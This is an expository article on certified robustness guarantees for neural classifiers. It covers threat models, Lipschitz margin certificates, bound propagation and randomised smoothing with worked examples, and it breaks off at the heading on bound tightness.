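# Certified robustness guarantees for deployed neural classifiers and the conditions on which they hold

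## What a certified robustness guarantee states

A certified robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof that a classifier's prediction for an input will stay the same under a stated set of changes to that input. Researchers developed such proofs for neural networks because changes too slight for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network return a wrong answer. Every guarantee depends on premises, and much of the disagreement in the field is about the premises more than the proofs.

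### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural classifier computes a score for each class in a fixed list and assigns the input to the class with the highest score. For an input x, f(x) denotes this predicted class. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. If a network gives "cat" a score of 0.7 and "dog" the next-highest score, 0.2, the margin is 0.5, and the prediction changes only if a change to the image eliminates that difference.

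Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies a small distance from an original input x and whose predicted class differs from the true class of x. Two measures of distance are common for images. The ℓ2 distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a change with an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps (the full range), 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 steps at once. On a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, changing every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, so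 limits stated in the two distances can't be compared directly.

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker can make and what the attacker knows and controls. Work on certification mostly assumes a strong attacker. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes one who knows the network's architecture and all its parameters but must keep each change within a fixed distance.

### Why testing against known attacks was not enough

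Attacking a defence and counting how often the attack fails can overstate its robustness but not understate it, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Most attacks on images follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. A defence that makes the gradient useless therefore causes these attacks to fail, but the adversarial examples may still exist.

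Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences without proofs from a single machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on spoiled gradients. They circumvented six of those completely and one partially. Their attacks also lowered the accuracy of adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, but did not refute its published claims. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences. The designers of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built with knowledge of the defence, and no single strategy would have broken them all. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the total at over 50 broken defences from leading venues.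 Defences keep failing because one successful attack is enough to break them, so a defender has to rule out every possible attack.

Testing has become more rigorous since then, but it has the same limit. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a standard suite of attacks, the top model for CIFAR-10 (a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes) correctly classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% under ℓ∞ attack. The second-ranked model scored 75.28% against the standard suite, but an attack designed for that defence reduced this to 73.10%. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still consider robustness to small bounded perturbations largely unsolved, and they call it a toy problem.

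### The certificate

A certificate approaches the same quantity from the other side. Attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and certificates give a lower bound that holds against attacks nobody has yet invented. Let B(x, r) be the set of all inputs within distance r of x. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, define a certificate as a yes-or-no procedure with the property

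cert(x) = 1 ⇒ f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x, r).

If a method certifies an input x at radius r, the classifier's prediction is the same for every input within distance r of x. The certified radius is the largest r for which the method can prove this.

A certificate is sound if every approval is true in this sense. It is complete if it withholds approval only where some input in B(x, r) changes the prediction. Li and colleagues explain the difference using the smallest margin that the predicted class has over any rival anywhere in B(x, r). If that minimum is positive, no perturbation in the set can flip the prediction. A procedure that computes the minimum exactly is complete, but for common networks the problem is NP-complete, and exact methods do not scale to networks of ordinary size. Most practical procedures compute a lower bound instead. If the true minimum is 0.3 and the computed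 bound is −0.1, the input is robust, but the procedure cannot approve it because the bound does not rule out a flip.

A certification procedure may be sound only with some probability. Li and colleagues call a procedure deterministic if it never certifies a non-robust input, and probabilistic if it withholds certification from such an input with at least a set probability, such as 99.9%.

After a refusal, the system abstains, meaning it does not rely on the prediction and may pass the input to a person or a slower check. A certificate that refuses every input is sound but useless, so researchers also report how often a certificate approves.

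A deployed system computes the certificate on the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the system certifies the received input x′ at radius r, and the attacker moved the original input x by no more than r, then x lies within the certified set around x′ and the classifier predicts the same class for both. This argument relies on the distance from x to x′ being the same as the distance from x′ to x. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that text edits need more care, because a certificate against an attacker who inserts words has to cover deletions.

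### Stability is not correctness

The definition does not depend on the true class. If a classifier answers "cat" to every input, no perturbation changes its answer, so a complete certificate covers every input at every radius. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) uses such a constant function to make this point. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with random outputs, in which the classifier returns one fixed class with probability 0.75 for every input. This classifier is also certified everywhere, but its accuracy is poor.

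The certified ratio at radius r is the share of inputs certified as robust at that radius. Certified accuracy is the share that are both certified and correctly classified. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that always predicts the same class has a certified ratio of 100% and a certified accuracy of 10%.

The gap between certified ratio and certified accuracy can also be large in real systems. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied a standard smoothing certificate to a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. The certified ratio was 70.06% and the certified accuracy was 56.08%, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong. For a larger vision model at radius 0.25, the ratio was 78.96% and the accuracy 55.23%, so about three in ten were wrong. For a news classification task with one inserted word fragment, the ratio was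 89.3% and the accuracy 84.7%, so about one in twenty was wrong. These errors do not violate the certificate, which guarantees only that the predictions are stable.

A certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted class. Cullen and colleagues point out that if an attacker has moved an image further than the threat model allows, the attacked image may still be certified with its wrong label. They think users will overlook this possibility.

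A guarantee can also cover correctness, but this requires a further assumption. Balcan and colleagues construct a learner that outputs a radius within which its prediction is provably correct, provided that the true labelling rule belongs to a family of rules known in advance. They also distinguish two requirements that people tend to conflate when they call a classifier "robust". The first is that the prediction for x′ matches the true class of the original x, and the second is that it matches the true class of x′ itself. The two are equivalent as long as no permitted perturbation changes the true class. If an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8, no prediction can meet both requirements.

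### Two meanings of "conditional"

All certified guarantees are conditional in the ordinary sense that they hold only if their stated premises hold. The attacker must stay within the set of perturbations considered, the deployed system must match the one analysed, and any probability distribution the guarantee refers to must be the right one.

Statisticians use "conditional" differently. They call a guarantee conditional on an input if it holds for that particular input, rather than on average over many. Zargarbashi and colleagues use this sense when they warn that their guarantee is not conditional on any particular input, class or subpopulation. Their guarantee still has premises, so it is conditional in the everyday sense. Here, "conditional" refers only to premises. A pointwise guarantee is about one particular input, and a marginal guarantee is about the average failure rate over inputs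 drawn from a distribution.

### One sentence for every guarantee

Given its premises, every certified guarantee specifies which inputs it covers, which perturbations it protects against, with what probability it holds, and over which random draw that probability is taken. The four kinds of guarantee specify these as follows.

- Deterministic margin certificate: for this input, against every perturbation up to size r, the network's prediction stays the same with certainty, and there is no random draw.
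- Randomised smoothing: for this input, against every perturbation smaller than the reported radius, the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise samples used to compute the certificate.
- Probabilistic robustness: for this input, against perturbations from a stated distribution, the prediction survives with probability at least 1 − ρ over the draw of the perturbation.
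- Calibrated guarantee: for future inputs from the same source as a calibration set, against every perturbation up to size r, the probability that the system approves a flipped prediction is at most α, over the draw of the calibration set, the future input and any internal noise.

The smoothing guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier built on the network, not to the network itself. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network, called the base classifier, gives most often when random noise is added to the input. No one can compute a large network's noisy class probabilities exactly, so the procedure estimates them from samples, and the failure probability, α, accounts for unrepresentative samples. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, so there is at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure reports a radius within which the smoothed classifier's output changes. If the sample is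 representative, the guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius.

Unlike α, the tolerance ρ applies to perturbations of a single input. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* to require robustness to most perturbations instead of all. With ρ = 0.01 and a uniform distribution, an input still passes if adversarial examples make up 1% of the volume around it. Their definition also requires the correct class, so the constant classifier fails it on most inputs. In the calibrated guarantee, α limits how often approved predictions are flipped across all future inputs, and the failures may be concentrated in one rare class. A 1% failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured over perturbations of one input or over future inputs.

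A guarantee can also cover the whole input space. Some margin certificates bound how fast the scores can change anywhere, not just near one input. They support what Cullen and colleagues call a global guarantee: for any two inputs within a set distance of each other, the classifier either makes the same prediction for both or abstains on at least one.

### Three reference distributions

When the pattern includes a random draw, the guarantee is stated relative to a probability distribution, called the reference distribution. There are three reference distributions, and they differ in who controls them.

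The defender chooses the distribution of the smoothing noise. Cohen and colleagues generate Gaussian noise in their own program at a strength they select, so this step requires no assumption about the outside world. The implementation must still ensure that the noise follows the stated distribution and that the attacker does not know the samples in advance. Zargarbashi and colleagues meet the second condition by drawing fresh noise for every query, after the attacker has chosen a perturbation.

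The distribution of perturbations describes what will happen to inputs in use: typing errors, sensor noise, changes of format. An analyst can pick a convenient one, such as the uniform distribution that Robey and colleagues offer as an example, but picking it does not make the world conform. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, handle this openly. They carry out the proof under a uniform reference distribution Q on a bounded box and link it to the true, unknown distribution P by an assumption. For any event A, such as a wrong prediction,

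P(A) ≤ K · Q(A) + ε,

where K limits how much more densely P may concentrate than Q inside the box, and ε limits the probability that a perturbation falls outside it. If K is 10, ε is 0.001 and failures have probability 0.0005 under Q, then their true probability is at most 0.006. The assumption excludes perturbations that crowd into a tiny region. An attacker who always submits the same harmful perturbation does precisely that, and no finite K then makes the inequality hold. Zhou and colleagues accordingly present their result as one about non-adversarial robustness.

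Calibrated guarantees also depend on an assumption about the world, in this case about the distribution of future inputs. They require the calibration inputs and the future input to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, so the calibration inputs can stand in for the future input. Zargarbashi and colleagues use between 200 and 500 unlabelled images for calibration. Only the unperturbed future input has to be exchangeable with these images, because the method accounts for the perturbation separately.

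Some guarantees rely on two distributions, one of perturbations and one of inputs. Zhou and colleagues first certify individual prompts against random perturbations, then extend the result to a population of prompts by counting the share certified in a held-out sample and subtracting an allowance for sampling error. They hold out only 30 examples per task, so the allowance at 95% confidence is about 25 percentage points. A larger sample would shrink it, but no sample size protects against a change in the kind of input that arrives. In their own setting, Zargarbashi and colleagues place a corresponding limit on the attacker, who may alter each input within the permitted distance but cannot control the distribution the inputs come from.

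## The case for margin certificates that hold with certainty

Some researchers hold that a security guarantee should not depend on chance. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that smoothing's failure probability, though usually below 0.1%, makes it unsuitable for security-critical uses. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add that anyone who certifies thousands of inputs at that rate should expect some false certificates. Since 0.1% is an upper bound, 10,000 inputs would produce at most ten false certificates on average, and possibly fewer. Still, nobody can tell which certificates are false, and lowering the bound takes more noise samples for every input.

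A deterministic margin certificate has no failure probability. In the simplest form, the system runs the network once and divides the margin by a constant computed in advance. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, however, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives examples in which rounding inside the running network invalidates the certificate.

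### From a margin to a radius

A function g is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Let F_i(x) be the score of class i at input x, and let y be the predicted class. The lead of y over another class j is F_y − F_j, and the margin m is the smallest lead at x. Suppose that every lead is Lipschitz with constant L. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, each lead falls by at most L · r, so it is still at least m − L · r. This is positive when r is less than m/L, so the prediction cannot change within that distance, and m/L is a certified radius.

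For a linear classifier this radius is exact. The score of class j is w_j · x + b_j, and the lead of class y over class j changes fastest along the vector w_y − w_j, at a rate equal to the vector's length. An attacker who moves the input in the opposite direction to this vector reaches the decision boundary at the computed distance. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) gives the ℓ∞ version, which replaces the length with the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, because an ℓ∞ attacker can push every input value in its most damaging direction at once.

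For a deep network, designers usually know a Lipschitz constant for the scores and have to derive one for the top score's lead over each rival. The factors 2 and √2 in the literature come from this derivation. Suppose first that each score separately has constant 1. Moving the input by r can lower the top score by up to r and raise a rival's by up to r. The gap can therefore close by up to 2r, so a margin of m gives a certified radius of m/2. For example, a margin of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.30.

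The factor improves if the whole score vector has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ2 distance. The squares of the score changes then sum to at most r², so an attacker cannot move both scores by r. The most damaging split moves each by r/√2, which narrows the gap by √2 · r. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the resulting certified radius, m/(√2 · L). With L = 1, the same margin of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.42. If input and score changes are both measured in ℓ∞, the factor is 2 again, because ℓ∞ limits only the largest change and both scores can move by r.

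The last layer of a network determines which factor applies. It multiplies a vector of features by a matrix with one row for each class. If the features are 1-Lipschitz, the lead of y over j changes at a rate of at most the distance between their two rows. Orthonormal rows have length 1 and are perpendicular, so they are √2 apart, which gives the radius of 0.42. Rows of length 1 are 2 apart if they point in opposite directions, which gives a radius of 0.30, and 1 apart if the angle between them is 60 degrees, which gives a radius of 0.60.

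In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) kept every row at length 1 but let its direction vary. They divided the top class's lead over each other class by the distance between the two classes' rows and took the smallest result as the radius. The class that determines the radius need not be the runner-up. A runner-up 0.6 behind with a row distance of √2 allows a radius of 0.42, but a third class 0.7 behind with a row distance of 1.9 allows only 0.37. The change helped most with many classes, because rows that are kept perpendicular must all turn whenever training turns one of them. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised the certified accuracy of a 15-layer network by 4.71 percentage points at radius 36/255.

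### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

A large margin guarantees little robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant L is unknown or large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

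The fastest way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. A linear layer stretches a change in its input by at most its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has constant 1. The product is a valid bound but often very loose, because the network reaches it only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 2 and the product is 4. But together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

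The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the whole network's constant, but its slack multiplies over many layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product overstated the constant of an ordinary small network by a factor of about 40. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues computed a product above ten million, while the steepest slopes they could find close to test images averaged about 96. With a constant of ten million, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of one millionth.

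Orthogonal layers remove most of this slack. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. Multiplying by such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a stack of orthogonal matrices has a constant of exactly 1, the same as the product of the layers' constants. Orthogonality also helps training because it preserves the length of the error signal as it travels backwards through the layers. Layers that can only shrink this signal leave little of it for training the earliest ones. For the same reason, designers replace ReLU, which discards part of the signal, with activations that preserve its length, such as MinMax, which sorts values in pairs.

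Ordinary training does not keep a weight matrix W orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies. The first adds a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity, but this leaves W only close to orthogonal, so the strict bound no longer holds. The second trains an unconstrained matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weight matrix, which is orthogonal for every θ but adds computation to every training step. The third changes the training step so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

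### Bounding the margin directly

Bound propagation does without a Lipschitz constant. For one input and one set of perturbations, it computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole set. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, in which the predicted class leads its rival by g:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
g = 0.35 − h₁ − h₂

At the input (0, 0), both neurons output 0, and the margin is 0.35. The attacker may change each input value by up to 0.1.

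Interval bound propagation carries a range for each quantity through the network, one layer at a time:

1. Each input lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ each lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
4. The lead g is at least 0.35 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.05.

The bound is negative, so the procedure issues no certificate. But no input brings g down to −0.05, because h₁ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.1, and h₂ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is −0.1. Separate ranges for h₁ and h₂ don't capture this conflict, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that the resulting error grows from layer to layer.

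A convex relaxation keeps part of the connection. Let z be the value that enters a neuron, here between −0.2 and 0.2. The graph of max(0, z) over this range has a bend at zero, which makes exact minimisation hard. The relaxation replaces the graph with the smallest triangle that contains it: the output is at least 0, at least z, and at most z/2 + 0.1. Every true combination of input and output lies in the triangle, so the minimum of g over the triangles can't be higher than the true minimum, and the bound is sound. Adding the two upper limits gives

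h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.2 = x₁ + 0.2 ≤ 0.3.

The lead is therefore at least 0.05, and the procedure certifies the input.

The true minimum is 0.15. A complete method finds it by branching, which means considering the on and off cases of each neuron separately. With both neurons on, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 0.2. With one on, the sum is also at most 0.2, and with both off it is 0. The network is linear within each case and easy to minimise, but the number of cases can double with every neuron, so exact methods don't scale.

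Current tools combine these steps. The verifier α-β-CROWN, built on linear relaxations that it tunes for each problem, won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2025, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026). The CIFAR-10 networks tested in that paper have only four hidden layers of at most 2,048 neurons. Intervals are loose but still useful for training. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that a network trained against its own interval bounds adapts until those bounds are tight. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that training still usually uses intervals, while the final check uses tighter relaxations and branching.

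The choice between bound propagation and Lipschitz constants depends partly on the distance metric. Leino and colleagues found that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a loose bound for ℓ∞, where bound propagation has worked well, and they restricted their results to ℓ2.

### Global robustness and abstention

Any classifier that uses more than one class has a decision boundary, and inputs next to the boundary can't be robust. Leino and colleagues deal with this by adding one more output, for abstaining. Let K_i be a Lipschitz constant for the score of class i. Their GloRo network gives the abstaining output the score

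F_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ y of [F_i(x) + (K_i + K_y) · ε].

The abstaining score is the highest score a rival class could reach, relative to the top class, if an attacker within distance ε raised the rival's score and lowered the top class's score as far as their Lipschitz constants allow. If the top score is still higher, the network returns its class and certifies the prediction at radius ε. Otherwise it abstains. With a margin of 0.6 between the top two scores and a constant of 1 for each class score, the abstaining score at ε = 0.25 is 0.5 above the runner-up, so the network answers. At ε = 0.35 it is 0.7 above, so the network abstains.

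The network therefore has the global guarantee defined in the previous section for any two inputs up to 2ε apart, because each prediction is constant within distance ε of its input and the midpoint is within ε of both inputs. A band of inputs on which the network abstains separates the classes everywhere.

Abstaining is never the correct label in the training data, so ordinary training penalises the network for uncertified predictions as well as for wrong ones. This favours networks whose outputs change more gradually with the input. On CIFAR-10, the product of layer constants fell from more than ten million to 15.8. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 58.4%, the best deterministic result at the time, and certifying all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds.

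A single constant for the whole input space must cover the steepest point, which reduces the certified radius everywhere. But Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of inputs a classifier can certify using local constants, another classifier makes the same predictions on them and certifies them all with its global constant. The theorem does not show that training will find this classifier, and in their CIFAR-10 network the steepest slopes they found near test images averaged only 3.7, about a quarter of the global bound.

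### LipNeXt

Most Lipschitz networks before 2026 had 32 million parameters or fewer. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to two billion by removing the parts that required the most computation, which were the convolutions and the methods for keeping them orthogonal.

A LipNeXt network represents an image as a grid of positions with a vector of channels at each one. In each block, the network adds a learned encoding of the position, multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, and shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, in four directions. It then multiplies by Rᵀ and by a second orthogonal matrix, adds a constant, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most 1. Only the shifts move information between positions, and without them accuracy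 on clean CIFAR-10 images falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Hu and colleagues justify the shifts by proving that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

Training takes place on the orthogonal manifold, the set of all orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step would leave this set, so the optimiser keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along it and multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of the resulting update. This exponential is orthogonal, so the product is too. Matrix exponentials take a lot of computation, but large networks are trained in small steps, for which the first few terms of the series are accurate enough. The small errors add up, so after each pass through the data the optimiser resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

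The table gives the results of Hu and colleagues as percentages. Radii are ℓ2 distances, with 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 rounded to 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. They trained a separate network for each of the two ImageNet radii.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 million parameters | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | – |
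| CIFAR-10, 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 256 million, synthetic images added | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, synthetic images added | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| ImageNet, 1 billion, trained for 0.14 | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 1 billion, trained for 1 | 40.2 | – | – | – | 21.1 |
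| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, the network with 256 million parameters certifies fewer images at the two larger radii than the one with 64 million, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. On ImageNet, the gain over earlier work is larger at radius 1 than at radius 0.14. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for the previous best Lipschitz network. At radius 0.14, BRONet, an orthogonal convolutional network with 86 million parameters, had reached 37.6%, and 40.7% with synthetic images. LipNeXt used no synthetic images on ImageNet, but it needed two billion parameters to exceed 40.7% by half a point.

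### Accuracy

Critics object that networks whose certificates hold with certainty lose too much ordinary accuracy. The ImageNet results support this. The two-billion-parameter network classifies 57.0% of clean images correctly, while the smoothed ResNet-50 described in the previous section was both correct and certified at radius 0.14 on 56.08%. The network trained for larger attacks, at radius 1, loses a further 16 points of clean accuracy. The objection is much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the certified network's clean accuracy of 92.7% is within a point of that of RobustBench's leading model, which has no certificate.

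In principle, a Lipschitz constraint need not reduce accuracy. Any two-class classifier keeps the same predictions if its score is replaced with the distance from the input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This new score is 1-Lipschitz, and its absolute value is the largest certifiable radius for that input. Any loss of accuracy must then come from learning, and more data reduces it. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

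Some of this loss is unavoidable, however. If a classifier is robust at radius ε on two inputs and gives them different classes, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. If two images of different classes are closer than that, no method can certify correct answers for both at radius ε. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that the best solution for their training procedure approaches a constant function as the required radius grows.

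### Architecture and attention

A Lipschitz certificate of useful size also restricts which networks a developer can use. The developer has to choose suitable layers and train them for large margins from the start, rather than add the certificate to a finished model. The restriction on layers may not limit what a network can represent. Brau and colleagues report a proof that 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. It is not yet known whether the same is true for functions with several outputs, as in classification with many classes.

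Attention is a harder problem. It is the central operation of transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average over the sequence. The weights depend on products between the tokens, so a small change in one token can shift weight between others that lie far apart. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any of the usual distances. If one token is zero, the rate at which its output changes grows with the variance of the others. Making the other tokens ten times as large multiplies this variance by 100, and their size has no limit.

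One reply is that real inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) makes this point and uses a finite Lipschitz constant for attention on tokens of limited size. A finite constant L is enough for a certificate to exist, but the certified radius is the margin m divided by L, so a large L can still make the radius far too small to be useful.

Others have changed the attention layer. One variant replaces the dot products with distances between tokens, which makes the layer Lipschitz, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves a constant of 1 for a modified form of attention, provided that every input vector has length 1. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) tested transformers built only from Lipschitz parts, and none did better than a convolutional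 network of the same configuration on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. *LipShiFT* (2025) instead builds on a vision transformer that shifts channels rather than using attention. LipNeXt also uses shifts, but its overall layout comes from a convolutional network. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

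## The case for randomised smoothing

Supporters of randomised smoothing want a guarantee that applies to whatever network people already use. Lipschitz certificates restrict the choice of layers, and bound propagation becomes too slow or too loose as networks grow. In 2019 neither approach could certify predictions on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues instead chose to accept a small chance of a false certificate, with a limit set by the user. Their procedure runs many noisy copies of an input through the network, counts how often it predicts each class, and derives a certified radius from the counts. It needs no access to the network's layers or parameters.

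### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise that changes every input value independently, with standard deviation σ. In symbols, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c).

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is heavy noise, with a standard deviation of half the brightness range. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs fall in largely the same places, so the class frequencies around the two inputs can't differ much. Cohen and colleagues' theorem bounds this difference.

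Suppose that f returns class A for noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and returns each other class with probability at most pB, where pA is at least pB. Then g returns A for every perturbed input x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the other classes share the remaining 0.1, so pB is at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If no other class had a probability above 0.05, the radius would be 0.73. When pB equals 1 − pA, as it does with two classes, the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

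This is a margin certificate of the kind described in the previous section. Cohen and colleagues point to a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. If these values are used as class scores, the margin is m = Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), each score has constant L = 1/σ, and the rule m/(2L) gives R. Because the noise sets this constant for any network, smoothing doesn't need the layer restrictions that give Lipschitz networks a known constant.

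### The proof for two classes

For a given perturbation δ, the smoothed classifier keeps its prediction A at x + δ if f returns A for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The analyst knows only that f returns A for at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x. The proof therefore uses the worst case, which is the classifier that meets this bound around x but returns A least often around x + δ. If even that classifier returns A more than half the time around x + δ, f must too.

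The Neyman–Pearson lemma answers this question. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved it in 1933 for a different purpose, which was to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from. A small example contains the idea. Suppose that noisy copies can fall in only four regions, with these probabilities:

| Region | Probability around x | Probability around x + δ | Likelihood ratio |
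|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The likelihood ratio of a noisy sample is its probability around the attacked input, x + δ, divided by its probability around the original input, x. A classifier has to return A on regions whose total probability around x is at least 0.7. Regions 1 and 2 meet this requirement, and their total probability around x + δ is only 0.3. Regions 1, 3 and 4 also have a total probability of 0.7 around x, but their total around x + δ is 0.8. The classifier that makes A as rare as possible after the attack returns A where the likelihood ratio is lowest.

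The general lemma replaces the four regions with a threshold t. Let S be the set of samples whose likelihood ratio is at most t, with t chosen so that S has probability pA around x. Any other set with the same probability around x leaves out a part of S with some probability q and includes a part from outside S with the same probability q. The part left out has probability at most t · q around x + δ, and the part brought in has more than t · q. The exchange can only make A more frequent after the attack, so S is the worst case.

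For Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio at a sample z is

exp((2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²)).

The likelihood ratio at z depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. S is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so the worst-case classifier is linear.

The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Let u be the distance from x to a sample, measured along δ. Around x, u has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so S consists of the samples with u ≤ σΦ⁻¹(pA). Around x + δ, the mean of u is ‖δ‖, and S has probability

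Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This lower limit exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which proves the theorem for two classes. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.4 can reduce the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.69 at worst, and the limit reaches one half at a length of 0.64. For more classes, the proof applies the lemma twice, to find the lowest possible probability of A and the highest possible probability of a rival class. These two probabilities are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

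The formula for the certified radius does not include the number of pixels. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 moves the input a total distance of about 194, but only about 0.5 along any one direction an attacker might choose.

### How tight the bound is

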